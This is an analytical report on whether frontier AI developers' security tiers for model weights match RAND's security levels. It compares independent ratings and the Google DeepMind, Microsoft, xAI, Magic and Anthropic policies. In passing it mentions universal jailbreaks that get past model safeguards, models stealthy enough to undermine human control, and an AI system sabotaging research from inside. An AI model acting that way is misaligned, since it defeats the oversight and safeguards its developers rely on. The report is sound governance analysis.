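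Security counts for 12 percent, about twice as much as in SaferAI's ratings. Under this criterion, companies should prepare to protect their weights and code, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, even from "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". This is almost exactly RAND's description of an OC5 attacker, so the criterion amounts to preparing for SL5. It also covers code, which RAND's scale for weights leaves out.

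As of 13 July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 5 percent on this criterion, Anthropic scored 3 percent, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored zero. Their total scores were 27 percent for Anthropic, 21 for Google DeepMind, 17 for OpenAI, 5 for Meta, 3 each for xAI and Microsoft, and 1 for DeepSeek. Full marks on security would have added about 12 points to any of the totals, enough to move OpenAI from 17 to 29 percent and past Anthropic. The category could therefore affect totals much more than SaferAI's, but in practice it added less than a point to any of them.

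Scores near zero are not surprising when the goal is SL5, because RAND had judged a year earlier that SL5 was not yet possible, and no company claimed to have reached it. However, the criterion is about preparation, so a company could have earned marks with a credible plan, such as one for new hardware or government help. The zeros suggest that Stein-Perlman found almost no public sign of such plans. They don't show that the five companies had no security or were equally secure. A company that could stop ordinary operations by foreign intelligence agencies and one that could barely stop an amateur might both get zero.

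On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and writes that he endorses the words more than the numbers. This applies especially to the difference between 3 and 5 percent.

In September 2025, Stein-Perlman announced that he was no longer maintaining the site. Some scores in other categories had changed since July, but the security scores had not. They reflect a judgement of what companies had published by the summer of 2025, so they predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy and the 2026 updates to the Google DeepMind and Meta policies.

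### Checking promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at an older set of promises. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, and Apple joined them in 2024. One of the commitments was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. The researchers broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and three of these concern weights:

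- Does the company have cybersecurity practices for model weights?
- Does it have a programme to detect insider threats?
- Does it limit access to the weights to people who need it?

A company gets a point for a security practice if the researchers found company documents showing that it follows that practice. They used only information that the companies had released by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A zero can mean that they found no evidence or that they thought the evidence was insufficient.

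OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83.3 percent. That is 25 of the 30 points, so the questions appear to count equally, which would make model weight security a tenth of the total. Companies averaged 53 percent overall but 17 percent on weight security. Eleven scored zero on weight security: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report cites a finding that companies did worst on protecting weights, which probably comes from this study.

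The average of 17 percent is fairly misleading because hardly any company scored near it. The 16 companies could get 48 points in total on the three questions, and they got eight. All eight went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which together got about half of the 15 points available to them. These five large developers had published something about their protections, while the other eleven companies had published nothing adequate.

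Some of the companies on the long list had little to protect. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House asked the same of every company, including those that mostly don't develop models, and they recommend tailoring such commitments to what each company does. They acknowledge that companies may keep quiet for security reasons and had not promised to publish evidence on this point, but they think companies could still say more without weakening their security. This seems right for the three questions here, because an attacker learns very little from a statement that a company has an insider threat programme.

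At least two of the zeros may reflect the date of the research. METR added Cohere and NVIDIA to its comparison between August 2024 and March 2025, so the researchers may have stopped collecting evidence before these companies published their policies. Stelling and colleagues, who did read the policies, gave Cohere 19 percent and NVIDIA 30 percent for security measures.

### Why the rankings disagree

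The best-known disagreement is about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, 21 percent to 20. They note that AI Lab Watch had Google DeepMind at 20 percent and Meta at 5 (the July 2025 version has 21 and 5). The Future of Life Institute also puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their rewarding explicit commitments in a policy, while the other two raters also count things like safety research and reports on individual models.

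In SaferAI's ratings, Meta gets 41 percent for modelling how harm could occur and Google DeepMind gets 13, a difference worth nearly three points in the total. Meta also has a clearer commitment to stop development if safeguards fail, which is worth about 1.3 points more. SaferAI would give no marks for a research paper, but AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 56 percent for its help to safety research and 29 percent for assessing its models' dangers. After weighting, these two categories provide almost 16 of Google DeepMind's 21 points but only about four of Meta's.

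All three ratings score Google DeepMind above Meta on security, so their disagreement comes from other criteria. SaferAI's security criteria add about 2.2 points to Google DeepMind's total and 1.1 to Meta's. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 5 percent on security and Meta zero, and Wang and colleagues give Google some points for weight security and Meta none. SaferAI ranks Meta higher overall, but its own security scores contradict the claim that Meta promises better protection for its weights.

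The next table shows the results for security, with the overall SaferAI score for comparison. The third column combines the two SaferAI security scores using their weights in the total. The Future of Life Institute does not grade security separately, so the table gives its grade for the domain that includes security.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Stelling and colleagues, security only | Future of Life Institute, Safety Frameworks | AI Lab Watch, security | Wang and colleagues, weight security |
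|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 37% | B- | 3% | above 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 30% | C+ | 0% | above 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 18% | C- | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 36% | C | 5% | above 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 42% | not rated | 0% | above 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 60% | not rated | not rated | above 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 4% | D | 0% | not rated |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | not rated | not rated | 0% |
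| Cohere | 8% | 17% | not rated | not rated | 0% |

The ratings are more consistent on security than on the overall ranking. Anthropic and Google DeepMind score fairly well wherever they appear, and Meta and xAI score poorly. Ratings for OpenAI and Microsoft are mixed. SaferAI gave both decent marks for describing their measures, but Stein-Perlman, who was asking about security against a much stronger attacker, gave both zero.

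This agreement is weaker evidence than four separate ratings would normally be, because all the raters depend on what companies choose to publish. A company that keeps its protections secret will score poorly with all of them. The ratings also borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's structure and evidence for safety frameworks, and Stein-Perlman's list of safety research in another domain.

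### Why a score does not give a RAND level

The ratings don't measure how strong an attacker a company could stop, so a security score of, say, 60 percent doesn't correspond to SL3. SaferAI gives marks mostly for how fully a company explains its approach. Suppose one company promises only to keep out amateurs, but lists every measure precisely and proves that the measures are enough. Another promises SL4 for its most dangerous models in a short passage with no detail. The first company could get full marks for measures and so score 72 percent on security, even with no marks for its goals. The second might match Google DeepMind's marks for goals, the highest of the twelve, but get none for measures and score about 18 percent, a quarter of the first company's score despite its much stronger goal.

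Amazon has the top security score in SaferAI's ratings, with 50 percent for goals stated in words and 0 percent for goals stated in numbers. It leads because it explains its measures well, and its 60 percent, compared with Google DeepMind's 36 percent, does not mean it meets a higher RAND security level.

Averaging causes another problem because it lets good marks elsewhere make up for a missing item, as in SaferAI's ratings and those of Wang and colleagues, while RAND doesn't let strength on one route to the weights make up for a gap on another. A company with good cybersecurity and limited access but no insider threat programme would get two of three points from Wang and colleagues, and would fall short of RAND's SL3 benchmark, which includes such a programme. Even three points would not establish SL3, since any insider threat programme, however weak, could earn the point for that item.

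The Future of Life Institute's letter grades correspond even less closely to RAND levels, because each grade covers a whole policy and reviewers decide for themselves how much security matters. Anthropic's B- could be consistent with almost any level of protection for its model weights.

Of the independent ratings, AI Lab Watch comes closest to using the RAND levels, because its criterion names one of RAND's attackers. But it tests only the top of the scale, so it could show that a company is preparing for SL5 and can't distinguish among companies below that. If Stein-Perlman had scored security against each of the five classes of attacker separately, readers could have roughly converted his scores to RAND levels.

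Stelling and colleagues publish quotes with their marks, and the quotes are more useful than the marks for matching a company's tier to a RAND level. The quotes show whether a company names an attacker, whether it covers insiders, and how firmly it commits, details that a percentage leaves out.

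## Which developers' tiers can be matched to a RAND level?

The wording of a company's policy sometimes shows where it falls on RAND's scale, but a security score can't. Google DeepMind names RAND levels. Microsoft, xAI and Magic specify a type of attacker but no RAND level, so any level matched to their tiers is the analyst's judgment. Anthropic also specifies attackers for its ASL-3, which is close to SL3 but has exceptions that need closer analysis. G42 specifies attackers, including state-sponsored thieves, for one of its levels.

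### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each one marks abilities that could let a model contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, recommended a security level for each of five thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, raised three of those security levels on 17 April 2026.

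| Threshold | What a model at the threshold does | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable result | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
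| Acceleration of AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 | Level 4 |

The security level numbers in Version 3.0 correspond to RAND's only in a general sense. A footnote, which is the same in both versions, explains that "security level N" means controls at a level "generally aligned" with RAND's SL N, and that Google is referring to RAND's "goals and principles", not to the benchmarks.

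Adopting RAND's goals lets Google use one number to specify the attacker, whether insiders count and how likely the attack is to fail, because RAND's definitions already cover all three. Level 3, for example, should mean that crime syndicates and insiders would probably fail. Google also has a good reason for leaving out the benchmarks. It quotes RAND's own caution about them, and a company that runs its own data centres and designs much of its own infrastructure may well need different measures.

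The drawback is that outsiders have very little to check. Suppose Google let single employees copy the weights without a colleague's approval. An auditor using RAND's SL3 benchmark would record a missing measure. But Google could answer that its other controls make up for it and that its security as a whole is still "generally aligned" with SL3. The word "generally" allows for some shortfall, and without the benchmark, outsiders have no list of measures that would reveal it.

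SaferAI's scores fit this criticism. It rated Google DeepMind much higher for its security goals than for its measures, which is roughly what one would expect of a company that adopts RAND's goals without specifying the measures for meeting them.

Google gives examples of measures in version 3.0. Level 2 may include physical security, authentication, secure storage of the model and detection of suspicious activity. Level 3 may add controls that stop one person from getting access alone, hardened infrastructure and steps to prevent data from leaving the network. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights, stronger data centre security and a smaller attack surface. These resemble items on RAND's lists, but Google says only that each level "may include" them, and it expects the measures to change substantially.

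### Recommendations with exits

Google describes its levels as recommendations for the minimum security that it thinks the whole frontier AI field should apply to a model at each threshold. For level 4, it adds that the field as a whole must adopt this security. Google also writes that its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels. This is plausible for a company of its size, but it doesn't give a specific level that an analyst could compare with RAND's.

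The policy also lets Google go below the recommended level. A model that has reached one of the five thresholds is acceptable for further development or deployment, as far as security goes, under any of these conditions:

- Its weights have the recommended level of security.
- Google otherwise judges the security adequate, for instance because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models.
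- Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

The condition about other developers matters most for SL4. If two competitors had models that could automate a research team and protected them at about SL2, Google could protect its own model at SL2, judge this adequate by comparison, and stay within its policy. The crosswalk should therefore record SL4 as Google's recommendation for that threshold, not as a minimum requirement.

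Google tightened this a little in version 3.1 by introducing the conditions with "if" instead of version 3.0's "if, for example", which left room for further ones. But the judgement that security is "otherwise" adequate remains, and Google now also mentions mitigations already in place as a basis for it.

Google is clearer than most developers about which weights the levels cover and when. It treats checkpoints (copies saved during training) and later versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. The security condition applies to further development as well as to release, whereas Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. However, Google commits to a full assessment before the first external release, not at a fixed point in training, so a model could reach a critical threshold before anyone knows that it has. Google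 sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical ones to reduce this risk.

Google uses the RAND scale in two ways that RAND did not design it for. It applies the scale to its thresholds on AI research, acknowledging that RAND did not write the framework for them but calling it the most useful reference available. Since version 3.1, Google's security measures are meant to prevent unauthorised changes to weights as well as theft. RAND's levels describe how hard weights are to steal, so they are a poor guide to protection against tampering.

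### What level 2+ adds

RAND's scale has no level 2+. Google defines it as SL2 plus measures designed to address insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Its examples are:

- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
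- simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries, including advanced persistent threat groups (the industry's term for skilled hackers, often backed by a state, who stay inside a network for a long time)
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond around the clock

The attackers in this definition are very close to RAND's OC3, but two parts of Google's text are evidence against equating 2+ with RAND's SL3. First, Google regards 2+ as weaker than its own level 3, which it writes may include the 2+ measures plus further ones, such as preventing access by one person acting alone. Second, Google writes only that the 2+ measures are "designed to address risks from" these attackers, while SL3 requires that the attackers probably fail.

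Comparing the measures with RAND's SL3 benchmark gives the same result. Google's insider risk teams match the benchmark's insider threat programme. Its simulated attacks partly match the benchmark's tests by an outside team, but Google doesn't say that outsiders will run them. The benchmark also includes approval by several people and steps against data leaving the network, and Google reserves the corresponding measures for its level 3. Google's general security framework uses several layers of defence, but the company doesn't say how many are independent.

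The most accurate entry for 2+ is therefore "SL2, with some protection against SL3 attackers". The plus sign doesn't mean Google is halfway to SL3, because nobody has estimated how often these measures would stop an OC3 attacker.

Version 3.1 could also confuse readers about how Google treats insiders. In the part on safeguards for released models, Google writes that its baseline controls already deal with insider misuse and that it needs nothing further at this stage. Insider misuse here seems to mean an employee using a dangerous model to cause harm, whereas the insider risk teams under 2+ protect the weights. The two problems overlap somewhat, because an employee who wanted to misuse a model without supervision might steal it first.

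The change to 2+ is easy to miss. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 on Google DeepMind's blog. In April 2026 the company added a note to the post about version 3.1, but it covers only new capability levels and more detail on risk management. Anyone who relies on that post, or on the version 3.0 excerpts in METR's December 2025 edition, would still put the three misuse thresholds at SL2.

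In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes 2+ as a stronger standard, especially on insiders. The post says Google "commits to a higher security standard", which is somewhat generous because Google only recommends 2+ and can still judge weaker security adequate. The post also criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This is a particular problem for 2+ because Google defined the tier itself, and there is no outside description to test it against.

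Version 3.1 also introduces two thresholds for less severe harm, which Google calls Tracked Capability Levels. One covers CBRN weapons, and the other covers models stealthy and situationally aware enough that they might undermine human control. Neither can be matched to a RAND level. For the stealth threshold, Google requires only that it judge the security adequate. For the CBRN threshold, it refers to a recommended level but doesn't specify one.

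Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the safety documents for Google's model of that name, notes that Google could not rule out that the model reaches various thresholds, so the levels may already matter in practice.

### Microsoft's High tier, step by step

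Microsoft scores its most capable models as low, medium, high or critical risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) promises that models scored as high risk will have security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". RAND's phrase for SL3 is "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Microsoft probably drew on RAND's wording, because it lists RAND's report among its sources of best practice, alongside general standards such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But the framework never mentions a RAND security level, so the match to SL3 is an inference.

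1. The attacker. Microsoft names cybercrime groups, which points to OC3, but only "most" of them. OC3 includes world-renowned criminal groups, and a company could stop most of the world's cybercriminals and still lose to the best. If Microsoft means most of all such groups, the promise might fall short of SL3. If it means most of the groups able to mount a serious attack on Microsoft, SL3 is right. Microsoft doesn't mention industrial spies or terrorists, whom RAND also puts in OC3.
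2. Insiders. Microsoft names them and exempts nobody. This is the strongest evidence for SL3, because RAND's SL2 leaves insiders out. The word "most" might apply to insider threats too, in which case some insiders would fall outside the promise, though Microsoft doesn't identify any.
3. How likely the attacker is to fail. "Protective against" is vaguer than RAND's "likely thwart", and neither phrase comes with a number.
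4. Which copies of the weights. Microsoft writes that it operates the infrastructure on which it trains and deploys its models, and that its safeguards cover the infrastructure, the model and the surrounding system. For models with a high score, it limits access to the weights of the most capable ones to core research, safety and security teams. This seems to cover training, internal use and public access. Microsoft doesn't specify what happens to a copy that runs at another organisation's site.
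5. When the tier must be in place. Microsoft requires the stronger measures before deployment. It screens models during the first stage of training, after that stage, after later training and again before deployment, and any model that qualifies for screening gets baseline security. The weights of a model that turns out to be high risk may therefore have only baseline security for part of the time before release.

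SL3 is the nearest RAND level. The match is fairly firm for insiders but less firm for outsiders because of the word "most". The timing is a separate weakness that a single RAND level would not show.

Microsoft's tier is more reliable in one respect because it depends on how a model scores before Microsoft adds safeguards. If Microsoft trained a dangerous model to refuse harmful requests, the model would keep its high security tier, as it should, because a thief can remove the refusals.

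The measures Microsoft lists fit SL3 only loosely. The list includes encrypted weights, several layers of controls in case some fail, and simulated theft attempts by third parties "where appropriate". It doesn't include approval by several people or name an insider threat programme. Microsoft presents the list as examples, so the omissions don't show that the company lacks these measures, but the case for SL3 therefore depends on Microsoft's stated goal.

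Microsoft's Critical tier is much harder to place. Models with a critical score get "the highest level of security safeguards", but Microsoft doesn't say which attackers those safeguards are meant to stop. It expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the devices or networks that hold the weights. RAND's SL4 benchmark also has hardware limits on how fast data can leave, so the Critical tier looks closer to SL4 than to SL3. However, Microsoft writes that the security practices for such models need further work and investment. It also hasn't promised to stop state attackers, so labeling the tier SL4 would overstate its commitment.

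The security wording has barely changed since version 1, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025), and the High tier still names the same attackers. But Microsoft has changed which models can end up in that tier, which a comparison of security tiers alone would miss. It now tracks five dangerous capabilities instead of three, having added loss of control and harmful manipulation. In 2025 it screened any model that it was optimising for frontier capabilities and any that used more than 10^26 computing operations in pre-training. In 2026 it screens models that fall under laws such as the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law, and existing models that it has substantially retrained.

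### xAI and Magic

xAI's claim that it can stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information comes from its Risk Management Framework. The claim excludes governments, so SL4 and SL5 are out of the question. It could in principle mean anything from SL1 to SL3, because amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates are all non-state actors.

The word "motivated" makes SL3 the most natural reading. RAND describes SL2 as protection against professionals who put in moderate effort or have no specific target, whereas someone motivated to steal xAI's model has a specific target. The reading isn't certain, because a determined professional working alone for a few weeks would still be within OC2's resources.

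xAI does not mention insiders. A disgruntled employee is a non-state actor too, and with a literal reading the claim covers one. But if xAI had meant to claim that its own senior engineers couldn't steal its models, it would probably have said so, because that is a much more ambitious claim than keeping out hackers. The fair entry is SL3 against outsiders and nothing on insiders, which means that the tier as a whole doesn't reach SL3.

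"Critical model information" is unclear as well. It presumably includes the weights, but it could also include training methods and source code, which RAND's 2024 scale doesn't cover. Unlike the other three developers' passages, xAI's describes its current security and sets no threshold that would trigger a stronger tier. This makes clear when the security applies, but leaves nothing to match to a RAND level for more dangerous future models. xAI may have revised its framework since, so the match applies only to the 2025 wording.

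Magic, the coding start-up, relies more on RAND's report than xAI does but commits to less than Google. In its AGI Readiness Policy, Magic plans to base its security measures on the report's recommendations, but it doesn't choose a level. The measures should make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors and eventually for state-level actors too. The promise about non-state actors is closest to SL3, and the one about state-level actors could mean SL4 or SL5.

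Neither match is firm. Magic doesn't give a date or a threshold for "eventually". It mentions internal compartmentalisation, which would limit what one employee can access, but doesn't list insiders among the attackers. RAND's recommendations cover all five levels, so a company that bases its security on them could be at any level.

Magic's stronger security measures are due once it sees evidence that its models are proficient in cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication or biological weapons. METR notes that Magic and xAI rely on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most other developers. A benchmark score set in advance would give a clear trigger, but Magic calls the capability levels in its policy illustrative and promises more detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. It is therefore hard to predict when Magic would have to strengthen its security.

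### The crosswalk

The third column of the table contains each developer's statements, with exact words in quotation marks. The fourth column contains inferences, except where a level is marked as named by the developer.

| Developer and policy | Tier or trigger | What the developer states | Nearest RAND level | How firm the match is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds | "Security Level 2+", with measures for insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors" | SL2 (named by Google as the baseline), with some protection against SL3 attackers | Firm on SL2, weak on anything above it |
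| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Acceleration of AI research | "Security level 3", "generally aligned" with RAND's | SL3 (named by Google) | Firm as a goal, but Google may judge less to be adequate |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Automation of AI research | "Security level 4", which the whole field must take on | SL4 (named by Google) | Firm as a goal, but Google may judge less to be adequate |
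| Microsoft, February 2026 | High | "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | SL3 | Fairly firm, weakened by "most" |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Critical | "the highest level of security safeguards", no attacker | None; the likely measures resemble SL4 | No match on the goal |
| xAI, 2025 wording | All models | "motivated non-state actor", nothing on insiders | SL3 against outsiders, none against insiders | Moderate on outsiders |
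| Magic, wording as of December 2025 | Evidence that models are proficient in a dangerous area | Measures based on RAND's report; theft extremely difficult for non-state and eventually state-level actors | SL3 against outsiders, later SL4 or SL5 | Weak, with no level or date |

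## Is Anthropic's ASL-3 the same as RAND's SL3?

Anthropic's ASL-3 is missing from the crosswalk above because no single RAND level fits it. Anthropic promises roughly what SL3 requires against outside thieves, but it excludes theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights, which SL3 covers.

### Two scales with similar names

ASL stands for AI Safety Level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines an ASL standard as a set of measures for safely training and deploying models. Each standard consists of a Deployment Standard, which covers misuse of a model through Anthropic's own products, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the weights. RAND's levels correspond only to the Security Standard. ASL-3 protections also include measures such as filters that block answers about bioweapons, which RAND's scale doesn't measure.

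Anthropic introduced its levels in September 2023 and based its first summary of ASL-3 security on RAND's report, which hadn't been published yet. The two scales therefore share some ideas, but Anthropic didn't define its levels by RAND's numbers. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic mentions RAND's report only in a list of guidance that it will align with "where appropriate".

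The two numbering systems match at level 2, where ASL-2 calls for a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", which is very close to RAND's wording for SL2. They differ at higher levels. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that ASL-4 security would protect against states, and Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) compares that standard to SL5. Anthropic also numbers its capability thresholds, and these numbers don't match its security standards either. For example, a model that reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold needs ASL-3 security.

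### Attacker by attacker

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the attackers that the ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to stop and some that are out of scope. The standard covers Anthropic's own employees, but a footnote limits this to what Anthropic calls basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. Employees who have standing access to such systems, or who "can request time-limited access", are sophisticated insiders and out of scope.

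| Attacker | ASL-3, version 2.2 | RAND's SL3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) | Covered | Covered, because SL3 includes weaker attackers | Match |
| Criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | Covered | Covered | Match, except perhaps for the strongest few |
| Terrorist organisations | Covered | Covered | Match |
| Corporate espionage teams | Covered | Covered | Match |
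| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered | Match |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Exempt | Covered | ASL-3 falls short |
| Employees whom a state has recruited or planted | Exempt | Not covered, because state operations belong to SL4 and SL5 | Match |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Covered | Covered | Match |
| State programmes that target Anthropic | Exempt | Not covered | Match |
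| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Exempt | Covered for their smaller operations | Possible small gap |

RAND puts untargeted attacks by capable groups in OC2, so covering untargeted state programmes doesn't lift ASL-3 above SL3, or even above SL2. The row on these programmes is easy to misread as protection against states.

The last row is harder to judge. Anthropic exempts a small number of non-state groups that can build new kinds of attack using zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. RAND sorts attacks by the resources of the operation, so even a very capable gang is an OC3 attacker if it spends up to $1 million and several months on the theft. SL3 would cover that operation, but ASL-3 would not if the gang is one of those ten groups. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on how it put the standard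 into practice, states the exemption more broadly. It exempts all actors at the level of advanced persistent threats and gives no number, so the exemption could cover more than ten groups.

The important difference is that SL3 is meant to stop employees who have access to the systems that hold the weights, and ASL-3 does not cover them. ASL-3 still covers insiders without that access, who would have to break into those systems much as an outsider would, though with a head start.

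Whether ASL-3 appears to match SL3 can depend on which part of Anthropic's policy an analyst reads. In the summary of version 2.2, the test is being highly protected against "non-state attackers", with no exceptions. This sounds like SL3 or slightly more, because a disgruntled researcher is also a non-state attacker. The exceptions appear only in the section on the standard itself.

In version 2.2, Anthropic also writes that its security standards protect weights from development to deployment, and its criteria also apply to copies on a partner's systems. It promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security until that security was in place, and to delete an existing model's weights if it couldn't protect them well enough even with temporary measures. These promises are firmer than Microsoft's promise to have its High tier ready before deployment.

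### How the promise changed

In its first policy, Anthropic wrote that at ASL-3 companies should harden their security against non-state attackers and "provide some defense against state-level attackers". It listed themes such as keeping sensitive weights in central, restricted storage, letting staff reach weights only through managed interfaces, and having a dedicated team attack the company's own systems. It promised to publish a fuller list once RAND's report was out.

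Anthropic replaced this text in version 2.0, published in October 2024. It dropped most of the specific measures, named the attackers it had in mind and set criteria that its security programme must meet. It said this would let it adapt its safeguards as it learned more. The change made ASL-3 much easier to compare with RAND's levels, because the earlier promise of "some defense" against states was very vague. But outsiders had fewer specific commitments to check, and Anthropic no longer promised any defence against states that specifically target it.

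Anthropic still published 17 groups of planned ASL-3 controls on its page of policy updates the day version 2.0 took effect. They include clearance levels for staff, research tools that give no direct access to model weights, office sweeps for listening devices, and fake model weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding, so readers couldn't hold it to the list.

Version 2.0 had a much smaller insider exemption. Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND also leaves state operations to SL4 and above, so this version was quite close to SL3, apart from the word "most".

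Anthropic widened the exemption in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, and activated ASL-3 later that month. Version 2.2 also changed the meaning of "sophisticated" from an insider's skill or state backing to their access alone. A junior engineer with no hacking skills and no foreign contacts is therefore a sophisticated insider if they can request time on the right system. The change took ASL-3 clearly below RAND's SL3, though Anthropic called it "a minor revision" in its update log.

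### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog, separately for the two capability thresholds that required ASL-3 security.

One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Here Anthropic worries about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. It thinks this is more likely through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably gets past its safeguards, than through theft. It adds that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they don't change the risk much.

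The other threshold is for models that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company's main concern there is an AI system sabotaging work from the inside, which usually doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

In its argument about jailbreaks, Anthropic compares how likely the two routes are but not their consequences. It aims to strengthen its filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. If the thief published them, many people would have an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic fears. So its argument depends on theft by employees being very rare, or on thieves keeping their copies to themselves. A spy might well do so, but a disgruntled employee who wanted to embarrass the company, or a gang that sold copies to anyone who paid, would not.

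The argument about automated research is better, because a model can sabotage its developer without being stolen. But it is less convincing for more capable models. Stein-Perlman argues that if others can immediately steal models that greatly accelerate AI research, a developer that puts much effort into safety risks losing the race.

### Can outsiders use the exemption?

Stein-Perlman objects that the exemption undermines the rest of the standard. He thinks SL3 was the right level for the models of summer 2025, because criminals might steal the weights and then publish them. He thinks the protection Anthropic claims to have against organised cybercrime and corporate spies would also be adequate if Anthropic had it. But he thinks the exemption probably applies to many insiders, and argues that "many actors can hack an insider by default". A company that can't stop an employee from taking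 the weights may not be able to stop a hacker who has taken over that employee's laptop.

Anthropic and Stein-Perlman give different accounts of how many employees the exemption covers. Anthropic refers to a "relatively small number" who might be capable of theft, without giving a figure. But its definition is fairly broad, including everyone who could request temporary access and every system that processes weights. As part of ASL-3, Anthropic made staff request access to weights each time they need it. This is good security, but it means the size of the exempt group depends on who may make a request, which could be a dozen people or most of the research staff.

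Anthropic's text is better on hacking than the objection suggests. Attacks by crime groups are in scope, even when the group takes over an employee's laptop. Anthropic's activation report lists compromised employee devices first among the six routes of attack it considered. Anthropic therefore does claim to stop outsiders who use an insider's account, but Stein-Perlman argues that this claim is hard to believe if the insiders themselves could succeed.

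Stopping someone who has hijacked an employee's account is somewhat easier than stopping the employee. The hijacker may not have the employee's physical security key, has to persuade a colleague to approve the request, and may behave oddly enough to set off an alarm. The employee has the key and the colleague's trust. A company could therefore be poorly protected against its own researchers but fairly well protected against strangers using their accounts. However, a patient hijacker could wait until the researcher has received approval and then act.

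Bribery and blackmail remove most of these differences, because the real employee makes the request. Anthropic lists coercion of employees among the attack routes it considered, but it defines a sophisticated insider only by access, with no exception for one working for criminals. If a gang pays a researcher with access to copy the weights, this could count as a cybercrime attack, which ASL-3 covers, or as sophisticated insider risk, which it doesn't. Given how well RAND's experts expected bribery to work, this ambiguity matters more than the one about hacked laptops.

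The footnote also doesn't specify whether staff at the cloud providers that run Anthropic's models count as insiders. If they do, the exemption covers people whom Anthropic doesn't employ or supervise. In the activation report, Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insider threats and approval for access. These controls should help, but they don't settle whether ASL-3 is meant to stop theft by a partner's engineer.

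Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic added the exemption just before it had to meet the standard, "presumably because Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard". The timing fits his guess, but it would also fit a company that checked its own wording before activation and decided that the standard covered threats it considered unimportant. He offers no further evidence, and the comments under his post include no reply from Anthropic. The changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the company's original explanation word for word.

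### What the activation report discloses

Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, but could no longer rule this out, and it kept open the option of returning to ASL-2. In the activation report, it mentions more than 100 new security controls and describes four in some detail:

- Limits on how fast data can leave the secure environments where the weights are. A set of weights is a very large file, so a slow exit gives the company time to notice a theft. Suppose the file takes up one terabyte and a thief can send out only ten gigabytes a day without attracting attention. The theft would take 100 days. Anthropic calls its limits preliminary and expects them to become low enough "over time".
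- Two-party control. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.
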